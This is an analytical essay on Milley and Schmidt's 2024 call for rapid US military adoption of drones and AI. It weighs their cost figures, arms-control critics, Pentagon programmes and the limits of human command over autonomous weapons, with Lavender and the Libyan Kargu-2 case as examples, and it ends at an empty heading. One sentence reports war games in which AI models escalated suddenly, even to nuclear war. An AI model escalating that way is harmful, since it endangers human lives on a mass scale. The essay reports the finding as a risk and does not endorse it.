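# Milley and Schmidt's call for rapid military adoption of AI, and its arms-control critics

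## What Milley and Schmidt proposed, and who answered

The retired US general Mark Milley and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt published the essay *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* in the September/October 2024 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations. They argue that drones and artificial intelligence are changing how armies fight, that the United States is adapting too slowly, and that it must quickly rebuild its forces around these technologies, with safeguards. Arms-control groups, human rights organisations and some AI researchers oppose much of this programme, though few have replied to the essay itself.

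Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the US armed forces, from 2019 to 2023. Schmidt, a former chief executive and chair of Google, later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government panel. In its 2021 report, the commission had already urged "more agile acquisition, budget and oversight processes", a line the political theorist Elke Schwarz quotes in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025). When the essay came out, Schmidt chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group focused on AI and American competitiveness. He discloses in the essay that he was also a longtime investor in defence technology companies.

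### The argument

The essay's reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Technology changes the character of war but not its nature. The nature of war is what stays constant: one side tries to impose its will on another by organised violence, with imperfect information, amid fear and death. Its character is how, where and when armies fight, and with what. Saddles and horseshoes made cavalry possible, and rifled barrels made massed infantry charges ruinous in the American Civil War.
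2. Cheap drones and AI now drive that change. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies through its own camera and often explodes on its target, can cost $500. Ten of them can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million, by the essay's figures, while the American and Israeli effort to stop it cost more than $2 billion.
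3. Rivals are adapting faster. Russia has sharply raised its drone production and has battlefield experience with unmanned vehicles. One Chinese company, DJI, controls an estimated 70 percent of the world's commercial drone production, and in April 2024 China announced its largest military restructuring in almost a decade.
4. Slow adopters lose. Before the Second World War every advanced country had tanks, aircraft and radios. The German army was the first to combine them well, and it overran almost all of Europe in 18 months.
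5. The United States must therefore overhaul its forces, and do so faster than its adversaries.

Milley and Schmidt qualify the third premise. They grant that the United States has the best AI systems and spends the most on them, and that no state is fully ready for the wars they describe. They worry that bureaucracy and industrial bottlenecks will keep American inventions off the battlefield. The German example is also weaker than it first looks, because the early adopter lost the war. They respond that the Allies came close to defeat, and that better German industrial management or an earlier atomic bomb could have changed the result. The example therefore suggests that slow adoption is very damaging but does not necessarily lead to defeat.

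The argument applies most urgently to Taiwan. To defeat a Chinese landing, Taiwan and its allies would have to hit a huge number of assault craft very quickly, and unmanned systems may be the only effective way to do it. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be capable of invading by 2027, although Milley and Schmidt think a full attack is unlikely in the next few years.

### The recommendations

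Four changes follow for the American military:

- Shorter contracts. The Pentagon relies on ten-year procurement cycles, which can tie it to a system long after the technology has moved on. It should sign shorter deals "whenever possible".
- More purchases from new firms. Five large contractors took over 30 percent of the Defense Department's contract money in 2022, and companies with venture capital behind them won less than one percent of its contracts in 2023. Milley and Schmidt want those shares to be "far more equal".
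- Small, mobile units with more independence. Their leaders should have the training and authority to make crucial combat decisions, so that a unit can keep fighting when an enemy cuts its link to headquarters. Special forces are the suggested model.
- Better training of soldiers to operate drones and use AI.

The essay sets no budget, deadline or number of drones for any of this. It is much more definite about the need for speed than about how large the new force should be or what the country should give up to pay for it.

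### The risks and the safeguards

Short summaries of the essay tend to leave out its "Risks and Rewards" section. There, Milley and Schmidt first argue that precise weapons could mean fewer indiscriminate bombings and that drones can spare soldiers' lives. But they add that civilian casualties in Gaza and Ukraine give little sign that wars are becoming less deadly. They also warn that an autocratic state could turn AI built for combat intelligence against dissenters. They criticise Israel, an American partner, for using its Lavender program to identify suspected militants with little human oversight, and cite a report by *+972 Magazine* that people spent about 20 seconds authorising each attack.

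Milley and Schmidt's worst case is a catastrophe for humanity. In war games, AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were more prone than human players to escalate suddenly, even to nuclear war. Milley and Schmidt also cite a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system mistook light reflecting off clouds for a nuclear attack and the officer on duty judged the alarm false, a human check that an AI system might not have.

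Milley and Schmidt propose two sets of safeguards. The first is diplomacy with China. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI risk, and their governments held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Milley and Schmidt call this dialogue essential, even if it begins only with shared language about AI in war, and they cite Cold War nuclear safety agreements as the precedent. The second set applies whether or not China cooperates. They say American military AI should be able to tell military from civilian targets, a principle known in the law of war as distinction. It should stay under human command, and the military should test it continuously in real-world conditions. They also want Washington to press allies and adversaries to adopt similar procedures, and to use economic restrictions to limit access to military AI for states that refuse.

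Milley and Schmidt do not oppose autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They expect a next generation of these weapons and want the United States to build it "in accordance with liberal values". They do not define human command or say whether humans could maintain it at the speed of the fighting they predict.

NPR's *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future*, an interview with both men later in August 2024, had a different emphasis and dealt almost entirely with urgency and procurement. Schmidt said that "autonomy and abundance" would transform wars very quickly, and contrasted a Pentagon process designed for 15-year weapon programmes with innovation in Ukraine, which took three to six weeks. He wanted the military to copy software companies by releasing a minimal product and then improving it every week.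 He also suggested letting the military spend five or ten percent of its budget on completely new things, an idea Milley liked but thought "a very difficult sell". Milley was more careful about timing, saying that the new warfare was "not here in full yet" and that current wars offered only "movie trailers" of it.

Schmidt raised one worry, that the technology could "lower the cost of war", but said somebody would invent it anyway and he preferred this to happen on American terms. Neither man mentioned testing, talks with China or human command. The interviewer never asked about these subjects, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believe, but a listener would have heard the case for speed and very little of the case for restraint.

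### Who decides to fire

Much of the dispute is about how much control a person has over an attack. Suppose an army sends a drone to hunt tanks. In one mode, with a human "in the loop", the drone marks a vehicle that its software classes as a tank, then waits for its operator to authorise the attack. In a second mode, with a human "on the loop", it attacks any tank it finds inside a set area while the operator watches and can call it off. In a third, the operator can't intervene after launch, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio link. The drone is an autonomous weapon in the second and third modes, though its airframe, camera and warhead may be the same in all three.

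The essay describes future soldiers sipping coffee and monitoring screens while an AI system manages the robots, which fits the second mode best. Schmidt used the same image in the NPR interview, with the person "on the ground drinking coffee" and an automated weapon in the air.

Lavender is instead a targeting support system, software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves people to decide whether to attack. A person who approves its suggestion after 20 seconds is formally in the loop, but critics call for meaningful human control, which requires a person to have enough information, time and power to judge an attack and stop it.

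### The rules in 2024

American policy on these weapons was Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic tests against an adapting enemy, and legal review. It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Senior officials had to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A tank-hunting drone that always waited for its operator's choice of target would have needed no such review unless it also had either of the other two modes. The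 directive also exempted supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary could waive the reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving "appropriate levels" ambiguous, and the International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* noted that it did not bind the CIA. The essay does not mention the directive, but its demands for human command and testing largely repeat what the Pentagon already required, while its proposal to put economic pressure on other states is more novel.

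The main international forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the work later passed to a Group of Governmental Experts, which reports to them. Decisions need consensus, so one state can block the rest. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the annual meeting's rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted the role of observers, so the delegates had to meet informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* gives the expert group's task as formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature",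 a compromise that left open whether the result would be binding. In November 2026 the 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

### Who answered

The columnist Austin Bay replied in *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future* (2024), two days after *Foreign Affairs* published the essay. Bay, who is not an arms-control advocate, complains that the essay dwells on weapons and neglects the wider system of leadership, doctrine and combined forces that makes them useful. Bay calls the prediction that autonomous weapons and algorithms will dominate future wars "a supposition", and notes that counter-drone weapons such as microwave emitters are appearing and that the United States, unlike Russia or Ukraine, can suppress an enemy's air defences.

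Schwarz, on the other side of the debate, is a professor at Queen Mary University London and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to the author note to Schwarz's *When War Becomes a Tech Product*. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* cites Milley and Schmidt's essay as an example of a story that helps venture capital investors, in which the established arms makers are unfit and digital innovation will win the next war. Schwarz calls the claims in that story "unverifiable". In Schwarz's telling, the story also includes perfect information and swift victory, but Milley and Schmidt write that battles are fought with imperfect information, and they never promise a quick win. The criticism applies better to their forecast that autonomous weapons will dominate, since no war has yet tested it.

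A third reply, from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2024, is broadly favourable. It endorses quick adoption but warns that people tend to overestimate a technology's short-term effects, and it predicts that AI weapons and autonomous drones will not be able to replace conventional manned weapons for some time.

Other critics dispute the position the essay represents. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, criticised Schmidt by name in *Venture Capitalists Are Gunning for New Frontiers in Techno-War* (2024), about six weeks before the essay appeared. Hartung accepts that Schmidt knows the dangers of AI. He objects that new weapons often fail to work as advertised, that faster attacks will tempt armies to remove people from the decision, and that faith in a high-tech victory over China makes war more likely. Two further attacks concern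 other articles that Schmidt co-wrote. Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022) addresses a piece with Robert Work, and an article carried by Transcend Media Service (2025) addresses a later *Foreign Affairs* essay with Greg Grant.

Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of more than 270 organisations formed in 2013, campaigns against the weapons themselves. It wants a binding treaty that "rejects the automation of killing" and guarantees meaningful human control. Fortune (2016) reported that Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross were already pressing states to base a new agreement on meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the argument to policing, where the organisation also expects governments to use autonomous weapons.

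Some AI researchers object that autonomous weapons threaten geopolitical stability. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (May 2024) argues against the spread of these weapons without relying on an ethical position about human control. It also says that developing fully autonomous weapons for deterrence "may pragmatically become a necessity", which concedes part of the case Milley and Schmidt would make three months later.

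## Is the case for urgency sound?

Milley and Schmidt's case for speed depends on the claims that cheap drones have changed the economics of war and that America's rivals are adapting faster. The evidence up to late 2026 is much stronger for cheap drones than for AI, and it shows more clearly that America is slow than that Russia or China is ahead.

### What the cost figures measure

The essay's figures for the Russian tank and the Iranian attack yield two cost-exchange ratios, which compare what an attacker spends with what the defender spends or loses. Using ten $500 drones against a $10 million tank gives a ratio of 1 to 2,000. Stopping Iran's attack cost at least 20 times as much as launching it. Milley and Schmidt cite no source for either set of figures.

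The tank example compares the cost of a weapon with that of the tank it disables, but the Iranian example compares the cost of an attack with that of a successful defence. It therefore leaves out the value of what the interceptors saved. The $2 billion may have been well spent if the missiles would otherwise have wrecked air bases or killed hundreds of people. The ratio is more worrying in a long war, because an attacker who can repeat the raid every week may exhaust the defender's interceptors.

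The tank calculation is also incomplete. The essay does not say how many of the ten drones have to hit, and an immobilised tank may be repairable. Many drones never reach a target. Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine lost about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Even at $500 each, those losses would cost $5 million a month, half the price of a tank.

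If jamming and misses forced an army to use 100 drones per tank instead of ten, the ratio of drone cost to tank cost would be 1 to 200. American drones also cost more. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme starts at $5,000 apiece, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. A hundred of those would cost $500,000, making the ratio 1 to 20. The attacker would still spend far less than the tank costs, so the essay's point holds even under quite harsh assumptions about the hardware.

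The argument is weaker once the comparison with tanks includes people. In Gardels's interview *AI & Drones* (2026), Schmidt says that Ukrainians now value killing a Russian drone operator even more than destroying a tank. By that measure, the comparison leaves out the drone operator, who is the most valuable thing the attacker puts at risk.

Schmidt gave Gardels several newer figures. He said Ukrainian drone units caused 96 percent of Russian casualties in March 2026. Russia aims to produce 1,000 cheap one-way Shahed attack drones a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors in the previous year. At the Russian rate, a year's production would be 365,000 drones, or about 600 for each interceptor. But this compares a Russian target with actual American output, and a defender doesn't have to fire a Patriot at every drone.

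Writing about the Iran war, Schmidt supposes that a defence over the Strait of Hormuz stops 97 percent of drones and missiles. The remaining 3 percent could still sink a tanker or hit an oil terminal, and the attacker would then achieve the rest of its aim through rising insurance premiums. The example explains well how a cheap attack can succeed against a strong defence, but the 97 percent figure is hypothetical.

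Schmidt names no source for the casualty figure, and he develops drones for Ukraine. The retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan report in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), another *Foreign Affairs* essay, that Ukraine assembled some 3.5 million drones in 2025 and that about 200,000 remote-controlled drones are launched there each month. Those numbers make it plausible that drones cause a very high share of casualties, but do not establish it.

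A person steers nearly all of these drones. Petraeus and Flanagan count thousands of drones with AI-assisted targeting among millions of remotely controlled ones, although jamming is pushing both armies towards drones that can finish a mission alone. Ukraine's experience is therefore strong evidence for buying cheap drones, but much weaker evidence for the essay's larger forecast that autonomous weapons and algorithms will dominate future wars.

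Cheap drones have not brought quick victories on land either. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that drones seem to make the front on land more static, because each side can see the other massing for an assault. At sea, by contrast, he said Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet, sinking and damaging warships worth hundreds of millions.

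In Ukraine, two armies that adapted quickly have largely stopped each other, which weakens the essay's comparison with Germany's early victories in the Second World War. It is still unclear how an army that had not adapted would fare, and Milley and Schmidt worry that the United States would be in that position.

### Are rivals ahead?

Milley and Schmidt describe America's adversaries as "in many ways, in the lead" but grant that America leads in AI itself. Both statements can be true if the rivals lead in adoption, meaning how fast an army puts inventions to use. Milley and Schmidt point to Russia's drones, DJI's market share, and the Chinese military's skill at pushing through changes. DJI's share shows that China has factories it could turn to war production, but not what equipment the Chinese military has fielded or how well it would fight with it.

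Scharre does not address the essay, but he also thinks the competition is about adoption. He rejects the term "arms race", which scholars use for above-normal defence spending that two rivals provoke in each other. Bloomberg analysed the Pentagon's budget and found that AI made up about 1 percent of it. "That's not even a priority," Scharre told Rodriguez. He argued that if American AI laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, the lead makes no difference to a military that is five or perhaps ten years behind the frontier. In his view, the contest is over which armed forces can reorganise themselves and reward experimentation, and it is unclear who has the advantage.

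Scharre therefore supports Milley and Schmidt's diagnosis but not their ranking. He also expects the shift to swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, to take several decades. That would give the United States more time than the essay implies.

Production figures look worse for America. Petraeus and Flanagan put American drone assembly at 300,000 to 400,000 a year, roughly a tenth of Ukraine's. But Ukraine is a partner fighting for survival, so the gap shows how much a mobilised country can produce rather than how America compares with its rivals. Petraeus and Flanagan write that Russia is learning faster than any Western institution, though without a coherent doctrine, and that China is investing heavily in AI for command and targeting. The essay's claim looks right for Russia in one field, drones in a land war. For China it is still a judgement about what a force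 could do, because no comparable war has tested it.

### Who gains from urgency

Schwarz attributes the sense of urgency to how venture capital makes money. A fund collects money from investors such as pension funds, buys shares in young companies and aims to pay out within about ten years. Most of the companies fail or do modestly, and about 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns. To cover the losses, a successful company may have to return 50 or 100 times the money invested in it. It raises money every 12 to 18 months and needs a higher valuation each time, which depends more on investors' expectations than on its profits.

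Defence suited this model badly. The Pentagon typically took 18 to 24 months to finalise a contract, longer than the gap between funding rounds. Investors who sold a startup to an established arms maker could expect a multiple of one or two, against 10 or 15 in software. Schwarz argues that investors therefore set out to change the Pentagon. They lobbied and hired former officials, and SpaceX and Palantir went to court over military contracts.

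Investors and startups also told stories of urgency, saying that procurement is dangerously slow, that the old arms makers cannot build what the next war needs, and that war with China may be close. The 2021 report of the commission that Schmidt chaired mentions China 604 times. Schwarz points to research suggesting that China may be less powerful and less threatening than these stories suggest. A plausible crisis is enough to speed up contracts, and investors can sell their shares before anyone learns whether it was real. In *Unicorns for Uniforms*, a shorter version from September 2024, Schwarz lists among these stories the idea that America is not ready for the wars of the future, which is almost exactly the essay's title. In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) adds that startups "battle test" their weapons in Ukraine, which raises their valuations.

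Schwarz calls such claims unverifiable because there is no evidence so far that a country can win a war primarily because of AI. Speed already has a drawback, since the Pentagon now makes more use of agreements outside the normal procurement rules, which are faster but come with less oversight. Schwarz does not say that all the investors' claims are false. Some may come true, and the armed forces might benefit from more agility.

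Schmidt fits this account closely. His firm Innovation Endeavors backed Rebellion Defense, a military software company, and he has financed drone startups in Ukraine. Hartung reports that he also founded a military drone company, White Stork, in 2023, and Gardels names another drone venture, Swift Beat. Hartung adds that Senator Elizabeth Warren and others saw a possible conflict of interest when Schmidt helped shape Pentagon guidelines on AI while investing in firms that stood to profit.

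The essay predicts that small startups, as in Ukraine, will create the next cheap drones, then discloses Schmidt's defence investments in a single bracketed sentence. That sentence is accurate, but it does not mention that Schmidt had founded a drone company.

A financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but does not make it false. Schwarz explains why investors would argue for urgency whether or not their claims were true, so the explanation cannot settle whether they are. People without Schmidt's investments also accept parts of the case. Hartung, for example, opposes the investors' programme but agrees that a few big firms are getting rich from increasingly vulnerable aircraft carriers and tanks.

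The large defence contractors have their own interest in slow change. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that nine AI companies raised their defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, but this is still modest compared with what the five largest contractors spend.

Readers can also check some of the essay's claims against events. The war in Ukraine has tested whether cheap drones can destroy tanks, and recent Pentagon programmes have tested whether the department can buy quickly. Only a war could test whether AI would decide a conflict between America and China. Readers have little besides Milley and Schmidt's judgement to rely on for that claim, so Schmidt's financial stake matters most there.

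### Miracle weapons, whole systems and soldiers

Hartung places the enthusiasm for AI in a long history of "miracle weapons" that failed, such as the electronic battlefield in Vietnam and Ronald Reagan's missile shield. New technology helped American forces find and destroy targets faster in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the wars still failed. Hartung also cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found small American drones in Ukraine were "glitchy and expensive", so the Ukrainians bought cheaper and more reliable Chinese ones. That example supports Milley and Schmidt at least as much as Hartung, because the cheap drones worked and American industry could not supply them.

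In *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine*, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026) make a narrower, harder-to-answer objection to the military technology sector in general. One drone obviously costs less than an F-35 fighter. Nobody has yet shown that the same is true of swarms that an army must keep replacing during a war, or of crewless ships and vehicles that depend on complex, unproven software. Abou-Elias and Hartung want companies to prove that their products work, and they warn against weakening independent testing.

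Bay faults the essay for neglecting the wider system around the weapons and for presenting old news, since American forces were already hunting terrorists with Predator drones more than two decades earlier. The history is correct, but the essay's argument is about price and quantity. Hundreds of $500 drones might overwhelm an air defence system that a few expensive Predators could not. Bay's emphasis on the whole system has held up better, and Schmidt has moved towards it, telling Gardels in 2026 that Ukraine was no longer a war of platforms but "a war of systems".

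Ferguson, a US Army major and historian, disputes the belief that machines can replace soldiers. The article never cites Milley and Schmidt, but it contradicts their prediction that future wars "will no longer be about who can mass the most people". Ferguson argues that when two technologically equal enemies fight for survival, each finds countermeasures to the other's machines and escalates, until both need large numbers of people to attack or hold ground.

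Forecasts that technology will transform war have a poor record, and most of the examples are American. After 1945 newspapers wrote about "push-button warfare", but by the early 1950s American soldiers were in foxholes in Korea. In 2002 the general preparing to invade Iraq expected to fight with technologies that had recently been science fiction, yet the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan each eventually required more than 100,000 American troops. In 2017 a British analyst wrongly predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025.

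Ferguson sees some use in drones but worries that faith in them will become an excuse for shrinking the military. The active American force, at 1.28 million in 2024, was already the smallest since 1940. Milley and Schmidt don't propose a smaller force, so the warning applies mainly to how others might use their argument.

An attack near Kharkiv in December 2024 supports both sides. Petraeus and Flanagan describe how a Ukrainian brigade sent in only ground robots and drones, which destroyed the Russian positions without exposing any soldiers in the initial assault. Infantry then seized the ground and still held it in March 2026.

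### What the Pentagon has done since

The best test of American adoption is Replicator, which the deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks launched in August 2023, a year before the essay. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) described the goal as fielding "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon gave the programme about $500 million in fiscal year 2024.

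Replicator delivered hundreds of systems, according to current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). The Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion, according to Responsible Statecraft, though the exact number is classified. Replicator's former director, T.S. Allen, called the result a win because thousands more were "rolling off the assembly line", MeriTalk reports, and Maher (2025) quotes him in a headline as saying "mission accomplished". Supporters also told The Washington Times (2025) that the larger aim was to change how the Pentagon buys. That may be so, but the programme missed its target of delivering a set number of systems by a set date.

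The shortfall supports Milley and Schmidt's complaint about slowness, but gives less support to their remedy. Replicator already had a senior sponsor, a two-year deadline and a preference for cheap new systems, so shorter contracts and new suppliers may not be enough. Schwarz does not see slowness as the main problem, and cites Replicator as a programme that matches investors' products and timetable.

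Drone Dominance is much larger. The U.S. Army says it provides $1 billion for about 340,000 small drones over two years, through a series of competitions that cut the number of suppliers from 12 to five and the price per drone from $5,000 to $2,300. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised tens of thousands of drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. At the rate of launches in Ukraine, the whole purchase would last less than two months.

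Small drones for combat units also do little for Taiwan, the essay's most urgent case. Milley and Schmidt want underwater drones, autonomous sea mines and aircraft that can cross long stretches of ocean there. Replicator may have done more for Taiwan, since Allen counted its work with the Navy on crewless boats among its main achievements.

Spending on AI has grown from a low base. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, and the Pentagon has given long-term funding to Maven, Palantir's system for analysing the battlefield and recognising targets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine AI companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the latest fiscal year. That is about 0.6 percent of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion, though other companies also sell AI to the Pentagon.

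Petraeus and Flanagan think the Pentagon is buying drones without working out how to command them. They found no joint doctrine for formations of autonomous machines, no major command assigned to write it, and no new force dedicated to unmanned systems. Revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, while Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks. They propose letting regional commanders issue provisional guidance, posting concept developers alongside combat units, and building some new units around people and machines working together.

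Milley and Schmidt also ask for new kinds of units and training, but their most specific proposals concern contracts and suppliers. Petraeus and Flanagan are just as impatient but want the military to work out its ideas before it fields autonomous systems at scale. Milley and Schmidt's own German example supports Petraeus and Flanagan, since Germany's early advantage came from combining weapons that its enemies also had.

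## Can fast weapons stay under human command?

Milley and Schmidt write that the United States must keep its military AI under human command, but their essay does not explain how to do this with machines guided by algorithms that make "split-second decisions." They expect the decisive battles of the future to take place in crowded cities, where armies will send these machines into the streets as robots and fill the sky with drones. They also warn that enemies can cut American communications more easily in cities, so commanders would be most likely to lose contact with the machines where they need them most. Petraeus and Flanagan found that the Pentagon has no doctrine for commanding formations of autonomous machines, and the essay does not supply one.

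### What human command could mean

A commander can leave navigation to software and still choose every target. In Milley and Schmidt's example of a real swarm, which Israel flew over Gaza in 2021, the drones decided together where to go. Letting software also pick what to attack is harder to reconcile with human command, which could then mean at least four things.

| What a person does | If jamming cuts the link | With a large swarm |
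|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack | The drone cannot attack | Drones wait in a queue for approval |
| Watches and can stop an attack | The person can no longer stop it | Nobody can examine every attack in time |
| Sets target types, an area and a time limit before launch | The limits still work if the drone can navigate | The same limits bind every drone |
| Orders the mission and answers for the result | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

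Of these, approving each attack gives a person the most control, but it fails first. Suppose 100 drones each find a target at the same moment, and one operator takes 20 seconds to judge each target. The last drone would wait more than 33 minutes, by which time its target would probably have moved. More operators would shorten the queue, but a swarm that needs dozens of operators does little to reduce staffing. A supervisor with a veto avoids the queue, because the drones attack unless someone objects. But the supervisor still can't study 100 attacks at once, so most would go ahead without anyone judging them.

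Limits set before launch are more reliable. In a 2021 statement to the CCW's expert group (reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states restrict the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, for example by allowing autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. Under such rules, a commander might release drones against tanks in a stretch of forest for 30 minutes. A timer works without a radio link, but jamming of satellite navigation could make a drone stray outside its area.

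The Red Cross also wanted a person to be able to step in and switch the weapon off, which is impossible when the link is jammed. Its condition about civilians would rule out using the weapon in most of the cities in the essay. A street that is empty at launch may have people on it 20 minutes later. The kind of command that best handles jamming and swarms is therefore least suited to the urban battles that Milley and Schmidt predict.

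The last meaning in the table can be met in every case because it doesn't require the commander to do anything during the attack. It identifies someone to blame for a mistake but gives that person no chance to prevent it.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Human approval can fail even without jamming. Lavender, the Israeli program that Milley and Schmidt criticise, fired no weapons. Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, a +972 Magazine article that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the program flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the Gaza war. The army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong, yet officers spent only around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Abraham's sources said the army treated the program's output "as if it were a human decision".

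At the reported 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Five people could finish in a working week. If the reported 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. These figures don't give the number of people killed, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and strikes on homes also killed people who were not on it.

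Checking the target's sex would catch an error only when the program had named a woman. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. An officer who approved every name would still be right nine times out of ten and might rarely learn of the mistakes. That officer would formally be in the loop but have almost no effect on who is attacked.

The army could have reviewed the names more slowly. At one hour per name, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 46 days. That is a long time in a war, but most of these targets were people at home, not incoming missiles that had to be stopped within seconds. Ynet reports that one intelligence officer described constant pressure to supply more targets, and that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample showed 90 percent accuracy. On this account, the army chose the pace without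 being forced to by the technology.

The Israel Defense Forces dispute the account. In a reply to *The Guardian*, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It said that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike, but it gave no figure for how long a review took. The IDF and the officers could both be partly right about the checks, since the IDF described what its procedures require and the officers described what people did under pressure. But their accounts of whether software picked out suspects contradict each other.

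The 20 seconds and the 10 percent are serious allegations from insiders, not established measurements. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were unnamed and that it could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to Israel's systems, but concludes from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which could lead soldiers to break the rule of distinction.

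There is even less evidence about the 2026 war with Iran. In his interview with Schmidt, Gardels says that the wars in Ukraine and Iran involved "AI-enabled precision targeting on a massive scale", but he doesn't name a system or give a number of targets or an error rate. When Schmidt discusses Iran, he talks about its cheap drones and the expensive missiles that intercept them. The interview is weak evidence that AI helped to choose targets in that war, and it includes nothing about how carefully people checked them.

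### Did a drone attack by itself in Libya?

Milley and Schmidt write that an autonomous Turkish-made drone struck retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, "perhaps the first drone attack conducted without human input". The claim goes back to a United Nations panel's account of attacks by forces loyal to the Tripoli government. Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops.

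The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes what the drones could do after launch, but does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself or that anyone died as a result. The panel's use of "or" leaves unclear which weapon made which attack, and the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode.

In a *Verge* article that Rešlová reprints, experts interpret the passage differently. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning guided the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the drone could work autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". The essay reasonably qualifies its account of the attack with "perhaps", but it describes the drone as autonomous more firmly than the evidence allows.

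Even a confirmed case might not have been the first, because Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is in control. After an attack, outsiders may be unable to check a government's assurance that a human was in command.

### Schmidt's answer in 2026

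Schmidt was more specific two years after the essay, when he told Gardels that people would be on the loop, supervising a network of weapons and intervening when something looked wrong, but "not necessarily authorizing each individual shot". He compared this with how armies have always delegated decisions down the chain of command. He said humans must always stay in the loop for nuclear weapons.

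One of his reasons is jamming. When an enemy cuts the link, a drone "either becomes useless or finishes the engagement on its own", and he expects every serious military to choose the second. He also expects pressure from less cautious enemies, which he calls the asymmetry of restraint.

Schmidt's answer largely clarifies the 2024 safeguard. Milley and Schmidt never promised that a person would approve every shot, and their image of soldiers drinking coffee in front of screens already suggested supervision. But Schmidt's jamming argument for putting people on the loop goes further. A supervisor who has lost the link to a drone can't intervene, so the argument leads to weapons that nobody supervises. Schmidt was speaking only for himself, as Milley did not take part in the interview.

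Whether a person chooses the target depends on when the link fails. If an operator has already picked out a tank and jamming starts when the drone is 300 metres away, the software can merely keep the drone on course for the target that person chose. If jamming starts before the operator has seen anything, the drone must find its own target, abandon the mission or crash. Schmidt's two options do not distinguish between these cases. An army could let drones finish attacks that a person has approved but forbid them to begin new ones, though it would lose some drones and miss some targets.

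### Mistakes and responsibility

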